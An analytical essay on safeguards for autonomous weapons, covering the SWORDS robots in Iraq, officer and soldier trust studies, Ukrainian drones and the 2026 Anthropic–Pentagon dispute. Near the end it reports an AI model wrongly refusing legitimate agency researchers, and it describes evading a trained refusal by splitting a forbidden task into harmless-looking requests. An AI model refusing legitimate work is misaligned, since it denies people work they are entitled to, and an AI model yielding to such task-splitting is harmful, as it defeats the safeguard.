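Both cases fit a rival view, that fear produces prohibitions and reassuring statements more readily than better engineering. Polls commissioned by campaigners encourage prohibitions. Human Rights Watch's *Europe Poll Supports Killer Robots Ban* (2019) reports that YouGov asked people in ten European countries in 2019 whether their governments should work towards an international ban, and it dismisses vaguer commitments as "diplomatic treading water". Swissinfo's *Poll* reports that 13% were against working for a ban and 14% gave no opinion, which leaves about 73% in favour.

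That question offered only a ban, while the American question in 2026 offered only safeguards, and large majorities agreed to each. Neither poll made people choose between a ban and, for example, a weapon with a tested geofence and human approval for every attack, so the polls don't show which the public prefers. The Ipsos answers suggest that many would still choose the ban, since two-thirds of opponents objected to machines killing at all. Horowitz and Maxey (2020), in *Morally Opposed?*, argue that uncertainty about whether the weapons would work may matter as much as moral objections. If so, good test results could win over more people than the Ipsos answers imply.

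A manufacturer or an army can also respond to public fear with a reassuring label, such as "semi-autonomous". Labels cost far less than engineering, so fear will create demand for real safeguards only if somebody outside the programme can check them.

Landmines are a partial counterexample. In the 1990s campaigners drew public attention to the injuries mines caused to civilians, and governments responded with engineering requirements (the 1996 protocol's failure-rate limits) and, a year later, the Ottawa ban. Public pressure was only one reason for the 1996 rules, but because of them, manufacturers supplying armies outside the ban had a figure to design and test for. There was no such figure in the polls on autonomous weapons, the robot makers' letter or San Francisco's policy.

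## What do military buyers and soldiers want from safeguards?

A safeguard that appeals to one military buyer or user may annoy another. Soldiers who patrol beside an armed robot need to know that it will not shoot them. Their commanders want the same, but also need the robot to hold ground and will have to answer for any civilians it kills. Procurement offices risk their budgets on a machine that may never work well enough to use. Foreign customers depend on another government, which can refuse to sell the robot or later withhold spare parts.

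### Three armed robots in Iraq

In June 2007 the US Army sent three armed ground robots to Iraq. The model, SWORDS, was a machine gun mounted on a Talon, a small tracked robot that soldiers already used for bomb disposal. A soldier drove it and fired the gun by radio, so it was not an autonomous weapon. The manufacturer, Foster-Miller, presented this as a safeguard. Future Intelligence's *US military deploy robot sentries in Iraq* (2005) quotes a company spokesman saying "all of the autonomy has been purposely removed".

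The Army had planned to send 18 robots in March or April 2005, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Army's Latest Recruits for Iraq*. The project's managers at Foster-Miller and the Army described the safety work completed by May 2006 in *Special Weapons Observation Remote reconnaissance Direct action System (SWORDS)* (Dean and Zecca, 2006). The tests included heat, cold, rain, dust and a three-foot drop. Two robots ran for 584 and 527 hours, against a requirement of 300. Soldiers fired live ammunition with SWORDS, used it at checkpoints and tried it against a mock enemy. Radio interference sometimes cut the operator's video, but the testers reported no safety problems from it.

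Army engineers also asked for three changes. The robot could no longer fire while moving, because its mount did not hold the gun steady. The controls warned the operator when the radio link was poor and required a set sequence of steps to arm and fire. A kill switch let the operator shut the robot down even beyond its normal working range.

Testers can learn little about rare faults from 1,111 hours of running time. Even if neither robot had moved without a command in that time, the 3/*n* rule would let testers rule out only rates above about one such movement in 370 hours. Three robots on guard for eight hours a day would together reach 370 hours in about 15 days.

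Magnuson reports in *Armed robots sidelined in Iraqi fight* that the robots stayed in fixed positions in Iraq because senior Army leaders, for safety reasons, did not want to send them on combat missions. Robert Quinn, a Foster-Miller vice president, asked, "Then why not just put it on a tripod?" An Army statement quoted in Shay's *Pandora's Box* (2010) says that soldiers used the robots for surveillance and guard duty and had not fired the robots' guns in combat.

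### What moved, and when?

In April 2008 Kevin Fahey, the official in charge of the Army's ground combat systems, gave a robotics conference a partial account of the problem with the armed SWORDS robot. He said its gun had moved without a command and, although it had never fired by itself, "everybody lost confidence in it". Popular Mechanics wrote that the Army had pulled the robots off the battlefield. The Register's *US war robots in Iraq 'turned guns' on fleshy comrades* (2008) then described them apparently trying to aim at American soldiers.

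Popular Mechanics soon corrected the impression it had given in a clarification that the blog opswarfare (2008) reprints in *Is it really an issue of "being taken out of context"?* Fahey had given no date for the movement, so it could have happened before the robots reached Iraq. He had also said a really bad accident could set armed robots back 10 or 20 years, but he meant one the Army hoped to avoid.

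The robots had not left Iraq either, according to Gizmodo's *Combat Robots Not Being Withdrawn From Iraq Says Company, Human Masters Safe*. Foster-Miller acknowledged three uncommanded movements, all before the robot's safety certification. The causes were a loose wire, a broken solder joint and a burnt-out motor that let a robot slide backwards down a hill. Engineers dealt with the first two by doubling the solder and adding redundant circuits.

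Foster-Miller had an obvious interest in playing down the faults, and accounts differ on which part of the robot moved. Fahey described the turret moving. Almost a decade later, Magnuson, in *Unpacking the idea of armed ground robots*, wrote that the chassis had moved by itself in a demonstration for senior officers shortly before deployment. The mount described in 2006 could turn the gun only 30 degrees to either side, so it could not have pointed the gun at a crew standing behind the robot, but a turning chassis could have.

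None of the three safety changes would have prevented such a movement, although the kill switch might have stopped one. The commander in Iraq therefore had soldiers weigh the chassis down with sandbags. This reliably kept the robot in place, but it also removed the mobility that was the reason for buying it.

SWORDS had problems besides safety. Critics quoted in *Gun-toting robots* pointed out that a child could disable it with a baseball bat or a blanket, and that insurgents could throw it into a truck and drive off. The Army had approved 80 more robots but did not build them. *Rifle Robots Rigged and Ready* (2007) reports that a spokesman blamed limited funding for the delay. The Army's acquisition office never sought the money.

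The commander of the brigade that had the robots in Iraq may have wanted more of them. StrategyPage's *Infantry* (2007) reported that the commander had asked for twenty. No other account confirms this, but it would fit the different risks that commanders and acquisition officials face. A commander might value a machine gun that soldiers can fire from behind cover, even if it never moves, while an acquisition official would have to justify the price of a robot used only as a fixed gun mount.

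Fahey himself blamed the Army's haste in developing SWORDS under an urgent request, without thorough engineering. If he was right, skipping that work saved time at the start but later kept the Army from using the robot as planned.

### Officers rate imaginary weapons

Before the recent studies of AI, Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald studied whether troops trusted remote-controlled aircraft. They found in 2017 that soldiers who coordinate air strikes preferred aircraft with a pilot on board when friendly ground troops were under fire. Drone operators disputed the finding. According to *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), people may refuse to rely on such technology even when it outperforms them, or they may trust it too much. The Patriot crews of 2003 trusted their system too much.

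*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports the first experiment on American officers and military AI. In October 2023, Lushenko surveyed nearly 100 students at the Army and Naval War Colleges, from which the US military draws many of its generals and admirals. Each officer read nine descriptions of an AI technology used in a large war. Lushenko randomly varied nine features of the descriptions, including precision, human control, civilian deaths and regulation, to estimate how much each one changed the officers' trust.

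On a scale from 0 to 1, officers' average trust was 0.59 for technology with moderate precision, 0.62 with substantial precision and 0.70 with maximum precision. The 0.11 gain from moderate to maximum precision equals a little under half a point on the five-point scale the officers used. Using the technology to gather intelligence instead of carrying out strikes raised trust by 0.07, and using it for protection raised trust by 0.05, although the evidence for the second effect was weaker.

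Officers also trusted the technology more when a human kept some control and when international rules governed it. *Trust but Verify* (Modern War Institute), Lushenko's summary for a general audience, reports that trust dropped sharply for strikes without human supervision. International oversight still raised trust when the technology contributed more to the mission. A lack of oversight lowered trust even when officers read that rivals such as China or Russia were adopting similar technology. This is some evidence that officers won't drop every restriction once an enemy does.

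Lushenko calls the officers sceptical, but even moderately precise technology scored above the neutral point of 0.5. The officers were volunteers at two colleges, not a representative sample, and they rated descriptions rather than a machine they had used. The descriptions also gave results, such as the number of civilians killed, that an officer would learn only after the attack.

Precision and oversight help both civilians and soldiers, but an officer may value them because they help soldiers. One respondent would accept civilian deaths as long as the technology saved at least as many American troops. The law of proportionality contains no such one-for-one rule. A buyer who thinks this way might pay much more for a system that recognises friendly vehicles than for one that recognises a farmer's excavator.

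In November 2023 Lushenko ran the same experiment with nearly 500 officer cadets. They trusted the technology more than the senior officers did and were more willing to accept mistakes in identifying targets, particularly when the technology contributed most to the mission.

Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, warned that officers can authorise AI weapons they do not trust. They may do so because a superior expects it or because no other weapon is available.

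### Soldiers ask for a stop button and a test report

Between December 2023 and September 2024, engineers at the US Army's Armaments Center asked soldiers more practical questions, online and after field exercises. *Soldier Perspectives in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports four questionnaires, with 88, 140, 22 and 10 responses. Most respondents were American.

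Some would never use a lethal autonomous weapon, some would use one only if a person approved each attack, and a few would let the machine do everything. They were generally more comfortable with AI that finds and identifies targets than with AI that attacks them. They wanted an emergency stop, a display showing what the machine was doing and why, and a reliable way to tell friend from foe. They also asked about weight, battery life and resistance to weather, as they would with any other equipment.

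The soldiers' answers about accuracy seem to conflict. In free-text responses, they asked for at least 90% accuracy in telling friend from foe, and some wanted 100% for friendly troops and civilians. But on the questionnaire about acting on the machine's stated confidence, they required only 70–80% on average. If a machine's confidence scores are accurate, a soldier who acts whenever the score is 80% will be wrong about one time in five. The scores may also be misleading. The patrol robot gave the excavator 0.93, which would satisfy most of these soldiers. Only 22 people answered that questionnaire, though, and they may have imagined checking the target themselves before firing.

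The soldiers' request for evidence is probably the most useful one for a manufacturer. They wanted to know how often the weapon had succeeded and failed on similar missions, to try it in bad conditions, to hear from others who had, and to see independent tests. Some thought they would need to stay close to an AI weapon and watch it carefully. A crew that has to do this gains little from the weapon's autonomy, so reliable limits could make the weapon more useful as well as safer.

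Combat experience leads some officers to insist on human approval. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, recalls leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all pointed to an enemy position, so he gave permission to fire, but the fire went to the wrong place and wounded two Rangers. Ramos thinks software that combined the sensor reports and flagged contradictions might have helped. In close combat on the ground, he would still leave the decision to a person, although he accepts that autonomous weapons may work in the open ocean or at high altitude.

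His story also supports the other side, because an experienced officer with good information made the kind of fatal mistake that human approval is supposed to prevent. Most proposals have a person check the machine's decision, but the safeguard he describes would do the reverse.

### What limits save and what they cost

A commander can put soldiers near the patrol robot if the launcher cannot point at them. Without that assurance, the soldiers must keep well away from it or pile sandbags around it. A stop function can also save money. The Indian Army ordered 480 Nagastra-1 loitering munitions, and their operators can call off an attack, land the weapon by parachute and reuse it.

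Pump Court Chambers, a group of English barristers, argues that manufacturers should design weapons for legal review from the start because this would also give them a commercial advantage. Each weapon would record what it does and why, and each update would come with a list of changes and fresh test results. Government lawyers could then approve an update without repeating the whole review, and the manufacturer could reach procurement and export decisions months before a competitor with an opaque system. This is plausible, given how often retraining can reopen an approval. But the barristers offer no figures or cases to support it, and they are advertising legal advice to the same manufacturers.

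Buyers can object that safeguards delay weapons and raise their price. SWORDS reached Iraq more than two years after the date planned in early 2005, although it is unclear how much of that delay came from safety work. A safeguard's price matters more on a cheap weapon. If a drone costs $500 and a second sensor adds $100, an army with $3,000 can buy six drones without the sensor or five with it. The sensor is worth buying if it prevents enough wasted or mistaken attacks, but the army needs test results to know whether it does.

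Requiring human permission also means the operator must stay within signal range of the weapon. SWORDS could be operated from up to 800 metres away with a clear line of sight, but from only 100 to 200 metres away when buildings or hills blocked the view. Shay, an Army officer who opposed armed ground robots in Iraq and Afghanistan, points out that an operator in a town might have to be within a few dozen yards because concrete and steel weaken the signal. The safeguard can therefore bring soldiers closer to the danger the robot was meant to spare them.

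### Jammed drones in Ukraine

In Ukraine, both sides jam the radio links of small attack drones, and pilots often lose contact in the last seconds before impact. A drone could miss most of its targets if it abandoned its attack whenever the link failed, as a cautious version of the patrol robot would.

Ukrainian manufacturers have added software that takes over at this point. The pilot chooses a target on the screen, and the drone follows it for the last few hundred metres without further commands. Kateryna Bondar, who studies military AI at the Washington think tank CSIS, reported in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of successful attacks from 10–20% to about 70–80%. These are field estimates without a controlled comparison, but even a much smaller improvement would explain the demand. The weapon remains semi-autonomous under the American definition because a person selected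 the target, but if the link has failed, nobody can stop the drone when a civilian car pulls up beside the target.

Other Ukrainian drones trail a thin fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming cannot affect. The pilot keeps a clear picture and can turn the drone away until the last moment. The cable adds weight, limits the range and can snag on trees, yet both armies use such drones widely. Their use shows that human control does not always reduce a weapon's effectiveness. It does not prove that crews would accept fewer hits to keep control, because they chose the cable to get the drone to its target.

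Crews have a more direct interest in limits that protect them. Many small drones carry an electronic board that keeps the warhead from arming until the drone is clear of the people launching it, and crews don't need to be persuaded of its value. The board serves the same purpose as the impeller on an old torpedo.

### Foreign customers and European money

A government can make a safety limit a condition of sale. NATO's fuze safety standard, STANAG 4187, requires independent safety features much like those in the American standard, and European buyers commonly cite it in munitions contracts. A company whose warhead has only one safety feature cannot win such a contract by offering a longer range.

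The clearest European condition on autonomy applies to development funding, not purchases. The regulation governing the European Defence Fund, which pays for joint weapons research, bars funding for lethal autonomous weapons that allow no meaningful human control over attacks on people. It still allows funding for early-warning systems and defensive countermeasures. A company that wants the money must therefore build in some means of human control, but the regulation does not prescribe a mechanism or a failure rate. European governments can spend their own money on weapons that the fund would not support.

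Export rules can also shape a weapon's design, though not always in ways that protect civilians. Members of the Missile Technology Control Regime, a group of exporting states, restrict sales of missiles that can fly 300 km or more. India agreed in 2022 to sell the Philippines a version of its BrahMos cruise missile with a stated range of 290 km. The 300 km threshold gave the manufacturer a precise number to design for. There is no equivalent number for how often a weapon may mistake a bus for a tank, so a manufacturer with a better classifier cannot count on getting an export licence more easily.

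### What does Project Agincourt reward?

On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth launched Project Agincourt to create an Autonomous Warfare Command that would bring together the US military's scattered drone programmes. A 30 November memo, obtained by Vincent (2026) and reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, says the command should begin operating by 1 October 2027. The command's approved mission is to build unmanned weapons quickly, cheaply and in large numbers, while "winning the cost exchange". The memo adds that the defense secretary can delegate his existing powers if Congress does not pass new legislation.

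The project's two leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, wrote in a letter of 19 October that "competitions, exercises and combat performance will determine which systems scale, and which are cut", according to the technology news site MeriTalk. They also promised not to declare weapons ready on paper. Neither the mission that Vincent reports nor the criteria that MeriTalk quotes include safety, civilian harm or unintended engagements.

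The approval rules in Directive 3000.09 still apply. Most purchasing appears likely to stay with the military services, according to an October 2026 analysis by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. But suppliers will compete on whatever the exercises measure, and the project's new purchasing process emphasises rapid testing and fielding. The Army has also told its staff to get autonomous weapons and combat vehicles to units sooner, by the 2028 fiscal year.

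Judging weapons by their performance could improve safety. An exercise with mud, jamming and tired soldiers can expose a fault that a laboratory test misses, and SWORDS might have benefited from more such exercises. The result depends on how the organisers score it. If they count only destroyed targets, a robot that destroys nine of ten targets and also attacks a dummy civilian truck beats one that destroys seven and attacks nothing else. The same scoring would give Patriot a perfect record for 2003, even though it shot down friendly jets.

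Rare mistakes are also unlikely to appear in an exercise. A weapon that attacks the wrong object once in 1,000 attacks has about a 95% chance of completing 50 attacks without a mistake. Combat would eventually provide more attacks, but the mistakes would kill people, and investigators might never learn of some of them.

Since 2024, Ukraine's drone units have earned points for hits that they can show on video, and they exchange the points for more drones. The scheme quickly steers money towards weapons that work at the front. A similar American scheme could deduct points for attacks on friendly troops or civilians. Units would then have a reason not to report such attacks, so someone outside the unit would have to check the footage.

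## What happens when a supplier sets limits its military customer rejects?

In early 2026 Anthropic, an American AI company, refused to let the Department of Defense use its language model, Claude, in fully autonomous weapons. The department, which now calls itself the Department of War, responded by excluding Anthropic from its supply chain.

### The contract and its two limits

In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. The military used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security, on other companies' platforms. Anthropic's usage policy allowed intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described these terms in an August 2026 ruling, *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department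 of War* (2026).

The weapons limit was a contract term, not a built-in constraint. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce it and could not see what military users asked Claude to do. Software in Claude Gov gave each request a risk score, but Anthropic could not read the scores and the software could not block anything. Once the department had deployed a model, Anthropic could not alter it or shut it down.

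In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Defense Department discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The department told Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the limits on autonomous warfare and surveillance. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

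### Why neither side gave way

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the department that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. He based this on the company's training and testing of the model, but the ruling cites no error rate that an outsider could check. Anthropic also said that giving up the limits would contradict its "deeply held values".

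The Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. The Pentagon objected to a supplier making the decision. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, wrote that Anthropic was seeking an "operational veto".

Michael's most specific evidence was a meeting on 4 December 2025, where he says Anthropic's leaders told him the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. A crew with a minute to decide, like the one that shot down the Tornado, could not wait for that call. The California court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other part in operational decisions.

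Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in an operation. According to *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), from the conservative site RedState, press reports that Anthropic submitted as evidence identify the operation as the January 2026 capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei later assured the department that Anthropic did not object to that use, and Michael identified no attempt to stop it.

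### From an ultimatum to a boycott

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and called his concerns "understandable", but gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. Otherwise Hegseth would declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the limits. Together, the threats implied that the company was both a danger to national security and essential to it. Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February.

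The government then took three measures:

- President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with six months for departments such as Defense to phase them out.
- Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the US military could do any business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence.
- On 3 March he formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two separate laws, which let him exclude it from military contracts and subcontracts.

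The next day Michael emailed Amodei a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here", but they did not reach a deal. Anthropic estimated that the measures would cost it several billion dollars in revenue in 2026.

### Two courts disagree about the danger

Anthropic sued in California over one designation and in Washington over the other. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company in the California case. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The law in that case covers the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage a system, and she found nothing to suggest that Anthropic would. The government conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's order to contractors.

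The government also stopped claiming that Anthropic could switch Claude off during an operation. It argued instead that the company might secretly alter a future version. Lin pointed out that the department tests each new model before using it and decides when to deploy it. But clean test results cannot rule out a rare fault, let alone a deliberately hidden one.

On 25 September, a panel of the D.C. Circuit appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The law behind that designation covers manipulation by "any person", not only an adversary. The majority reasoned that Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, even if it does so with "noble intentions". Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained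 AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail.

The evidence for that concern was weak. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's summary, the majority relied partly on Claude's refusal to answer researchers at one agency, apparently the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the commercial version. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The incident shows that a trained refusal can obstruct a legitimate user, but it gives little indication of how often Claude Gov would do so.

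At the hearing in May, one judge in the majority had called the model a "fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. That is a reason for caution about any supplier's language model, and in California the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than similar models.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the second law also required malicious intent. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, as Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. No decision was public by early December.

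The Pentagon can therefore still exclude Claude from its contracts under the second law, although the California injunction blocks the first designation and the wider boycott. Contractors have to remove Anthropic's products only when a contracting officer tells them to in writing, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*.

### OpenAI's agreement

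Hours after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department. The contract language OpenAI published lets the department use the company's models for "all lawful purposes". It adds that the models will not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law, regulation or department policy requires human control.

OpenAI's terms prohibit much less than Anthropic's limit did, because Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve every attack. Suppose the Army gets approval for the new patrol robot, which attacks without permission when the enemy jams its radio. Anthropic's terms would still forbid using Claude to select the robot's targets, but OpenAI's would allow its model to do so unless another rule required human control.

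OpenAI said that the contract ties the department to the laws and policies in force when the two sides signed it. If so, relaxing the directive later would not change the contract's limit. But that limit would still come from the department's own rules rather than from OpenAI's judgement of what its models can do safely.

### Does the cloud keep a model out of weapons?

OpenAI also claimed a technical safeguard: its models would run only in the cloud, while a fully autonomous weapon, it argued, would need a model on board. The new patrol robot would need one when its radio is jammed, because it could not reach a distant server.

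But a weapon can be autonomous wherever its software runs. Suppose the original patrol robot sends its picture to the cloud, where a model approves the attack in place of the operator. The robot has then selected and attacked a target without any action by a person.

The delay in getting an answer from a distant model rules out some uses. If the delay is two seconds, a drone flying at 30 m/s travels 60 metres in that time, which hardly matters when the target is a parked tank. An incoming missile flying at 600 m/s would cover 1.2 km, so a distant model would be a poor choice for a ship's last line of defence.

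Keeping a large model in a data centre does not prevent its use for autonomous weapons, because it can do its work before launch. It could pick 50 targets from satellite images and send the coordinates to drones that need no further connection. It could also label the pictures that engineers use to train a smaller classifier that runs on the weapon.

The cloud is more useful as a place to run other checks. OpenAI said it would run its own safety software on the system and involve staff with security clearances. If it controls that software, it can block a forbidden request, which Anthropic could not do with Claude Gov. But the software can enforce the limit only if it can identify a request's purpose. The same question, "Which of these vehicles is a tank?", might come from an analyst writing a report or from a drone about to attack.

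Amodei dismissed OpenAI's arrangement as "safety theater" in an internal memo that the news site The Information published. OpenAI had just won the business Anthropic lost, but outsiders cannot easily check whether his criticism was right, because the important tests would take place on classified systems. If OpenAI's description is accurate, the Pentagon accepted a supplier with more power to interrupt an operation than Anthropic had.

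### Google's pledge

Google had set itself a broader limit in 2018, after thousands of employees protested against its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. The company decided not to renew the contract and published AI principles in which it promised not to develop AI for weapons or other technologies whose main purpose was to injure people.

Google removed the promise in February 2025. Two senior executives argued in a blog post that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together to support national security. Like the robot makers' 2022 pledge, Google's promise was voluntary, and the company could drop it without the agreement of any customer or regulator. The promise affected at least one contract, but neither military planners nor opponents of autonomous weapons could rely on it lasting.

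### Four ways a supplier can set a limit

A supplier can write a limit into the contract, train the model to refuse, control where the model runs, or withdraw its service. These measures differ in who can check and remove them, and in how they affect soldiers using the product.

| Tool | Who can check it? | Who can remove it? | What happens in the middle of an operation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract term | The customer, and the supplier if it can see how the customer uses the product | Both sides together, though the customer can also break it | The product keeps working, and any dispute comes later |
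| Trained refusal | Anyone who can test the model, but only by trying examples | The supplier, or a customer that can retrain the model | The model may refuse a legitimate task or carry out a forbidden one |
| Control over where the model runs | Whoever runs the servers | Whoever runs the servers, or a customer that gets its own copy | The model is unavailable if the connection fails |
| Withdrawal of service | Both sides | The supplier, unless the government compels it to continue | A service on the supplier's servers stops, but a copy on the customer's keeps working |

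Of the limits a supplier can set, a contract term interferes least with an operation, but a supplier that cannot see how the military uses its product may never learn of a violation. Even if it does and goes to court, the court cannot reverse an attack that has already happened.

A trained refusal is a built-in constraint because the model enforces it without anyone's help. But the refusal is part of the model's own decision-making, so it is not a hard limit. The user can often get round it by splitting a forbidden task into harmless-looking requests, such as one to find vehicles and another to rank them.

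Refusals can also stop work the supplier never meant to prevent. If a model refuses none of 300 typical military requests in testing, it could still refuse up to about 1% of such requests, by the 3/*n* rule. A headquarters that sends 1,000 a day could then face up to about ten unexpected refusals daily, perhaps a few of them during an attack. The appeals court's worry was reasonable for this tool, even though the evidence about Claude Gov was weak.

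A supplier's control over a service has already affected a military operation. In 2022 Ukraine wanted to use Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, to guide drone boats towards the Russian fleet near Crimea. SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, refused a request to activate coverage there, saying it would have made the company complicit in a major act of war. Ukraine's commanders could not override him, because SpaceX ran the network.

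The department's existing copy of Claude Gov, by contrast, would have kept running even if Anthropic had declined to supply the next model. Amodei also offered to help the department move to another supplier. A withdrawal with several months' notice gives the customer time to test a replacement.

### Who should decide?

One argument for leaving the decision to government is accountability. Voters can remove a president, Congress can cut off funding or pass a law, and courts can review what officials do, but nobody elects the chief executive of an AI company. Commanders may also have secret intelligence about a threat that they cannot share with a supplier, so the company may be judging a use it does not understand.

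The argument applies even if Anthropic's limits were wise. Another supplier might refuse to help defend a particular ally, or change its rules after a new investor takes control. An army that buys from 20 companies could face 20 sets of rules, some of which conflict. Joel Thayer, a senior fellow at the America First Policy Institute, filed a brief supporting the government in the Washington case. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, he objects to the "operational uncertainty" that arises when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful military uses (Thayer, 2026). On this view, people who want to ban autonomous weapons should persuade Congress, and a company should not impose the ban by private contract.

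The first argument for letting the maker set limits is that its engineers have seen the model fail in ways that a buyer may not think to test. A company that makes car brakes can refuse to sell them for an aircraft, even if the buyer accepts the risk and the sale is legal. The people under the aircraft have not agreed to that risk, just as the farmer in his excavator and the soldiers beside the robot have not agreed to the risk that its model fails.

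The government can decide what is lawful, but that does not entitle it to every company's help. Many lawful uses of a product are unsafe. American law does not ban lethal autonomous weapons, so terms allowing "all lawful uses" would leave the safety of such a weapon mainly to the department's own reviews. Those reviews may be rigorous, but the department conducts them largely in secret and can change its own rules. If the maker refuses, the buyer at least learns that the maker does not trust its product with the task.

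The maker's argument is easier to defend when it rests on evidence that can change. If tests showed that Claude made fewer targeting errors than soldiers under the same conditions, Anthropic would have to lift the limit or admit that its real objection was moral. It may still refuse on moral grounds, but its engineers' expertise gives it no special authority on moral questions.

The two principles can mostly coexist if the supplier states its limits before the sale and the government is free to buy elsewhere. Each side went further than its principle required. If Michael's account of the December meeting is right, Anthropic wanted to rule on exceptions during operations, when it would have had the least information and soldiers would have had the least time. The government could have stopped at ending the contract and buying another model, but it also tried to stop military contractors from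 doing unrelated business with Anthropic.

The appeals court's decision could discourage suppliers from building in limits that the Pentagon has not requested. *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*, a law firm analysis in National Law Review, says the ruling may let the government exclude other American companies whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs. A manufacturer that programs its drones to refuse targets near hospitals might worry that the Pentagon will treat the feature as a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon could remove that worry by writing the restriction into its own requirements.

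## Can a constraint be guaranteed?

A manufacturer that "guarantees" its patrol robot will not cross the river could mean that engineers have proved this mathematically, that trials show the robot crosses no more than once in 1,000 patrols, or that nobody can switch the boundary off. A buyer should ask which one the manufacturer means, because evidence for one does little to support the others.

### Proofs, failure rates and permanence

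A proof applies to a mathematical model of the machine and its surroundings. For the patrol robot, engineers can prove that it will always stop before the river if its reaction time, braking and position error stay within assumed limits. The proof rules out every exception under those assumptions, which no amount of testing could do. It doesn't cover ice, because the robot brakes less effectively on ice than the engineers assumed.

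Proofs about software work the same way. seL4 is an open-source operating-system kernel, the core program that keeps a computer's other programs apart. It has a machine-checked proof that its code matches its specification, assuming the processor works as documented. Designers could use seL4 to stop the robot's navigation software from interfering with the monitor, but that separation would hold even if the monitor had the wrong map.

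A bound on failure comes from trials, such as the 300 clean runs that put the robot's failure rate below about 1%. It covers causes nobody thought of, including loose wires, if they appear often enough in the tests. It applies only to the conditions and the version of the robot tested.

A constraint is permanent if it is still in place when the robot is used in war. Digital signatures, locked settings and inspections can make removing it slow, expensive or easy to notice. They offer much less protection against an owner who holds the signing keys and has the means to modify the robot.

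A buyer needs a sound proof, assumptions that hold on patrol, and crews who leave the boundary on. The weakest of the three determines most of the risk. Suppose the proof is sound, but its assumptions fail on 1 patrol in 500 and crews switch the boundary off on 1 patrol in 50. The chance that the village is unprotected on a given patrol is then at most 0.2% + 2%, or 2.2%. A more elaborate proof would not change that figure. Perfect brakes and sensors would remove less than a tenth of it, while locking the settings screen so crews can't switch the boundary off could remove most of it.

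### The case against any guarantee

Sceptics argue first that the rule itself may be badly specified. Suppose a rule forbids attacks within 200 m of a hospital, and the robot's map marks each hospital as a single point. If one wing of a large hospital is 250 m from that point, the robot can attack a vehicle parked beside the wing without breaking the rule.

Even a well-written rule depends on measurements, which may be wrong. The robot whose position signal was off by 30 m stopped on the wrong side of the boundary, while its own data showed no violation.

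Bad weather can cause false measurements, and an enemy can also cause them deliberately. In 2019 the Washington research group C4ADS reported that false satellite signals had misled the navigation systems of more than 1,300 civilian ships since 2016, mainly around Russia, Crimea and Syria. If an enemy makes a fault that testers saw on 1 patrol in 1,000 happen every night, the failure rate from the tests no longer applies.

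Software updates can also break the boundary. If engineers update the robot every week, and each update has a 1% chance of breaking the boundary without anyone noticing, the chance of at least one such break in a year is 1 − 0.99⁵², or about 41%.

Finally, the owner may remove the limit. Russian forces in Ukraine have flown Chinese-made DJI camera drones with modified software that removes the factory limits on where the drones can fly. The manufacturer may also drop a limit, as DJI did in January 2025 when it replaced its compulsory no-fly zones in the United States with warnings that pilots can dismiss.

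Any one of these steps defeats an unconditional guarantee, so the sceptics are right that no army can have one. But the argument is much stronger against some limits than others. A drifting mine with a plug that dissolves in seawater has no map, classifier or weekly update. An owner could still seal the plug, but would gain little, and the mine might drift back into the owner's ships.

### Smaller tasks and simpler limits

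One reply is to narrow the robot's task. A robot that patrols a strip of desert between two fences might need testing on three kinds of ground, in four kinds of weather, and by day and night. That makes 24 combinations, which would take 7,200 runs at 300 runs each. A market town might add ten conditions that are either present or absent, such as a parked bus, a crowd or a power cut. Each one doubles the number of combinations, making 24,576 in total, and the same testing would take more than seven million runs.

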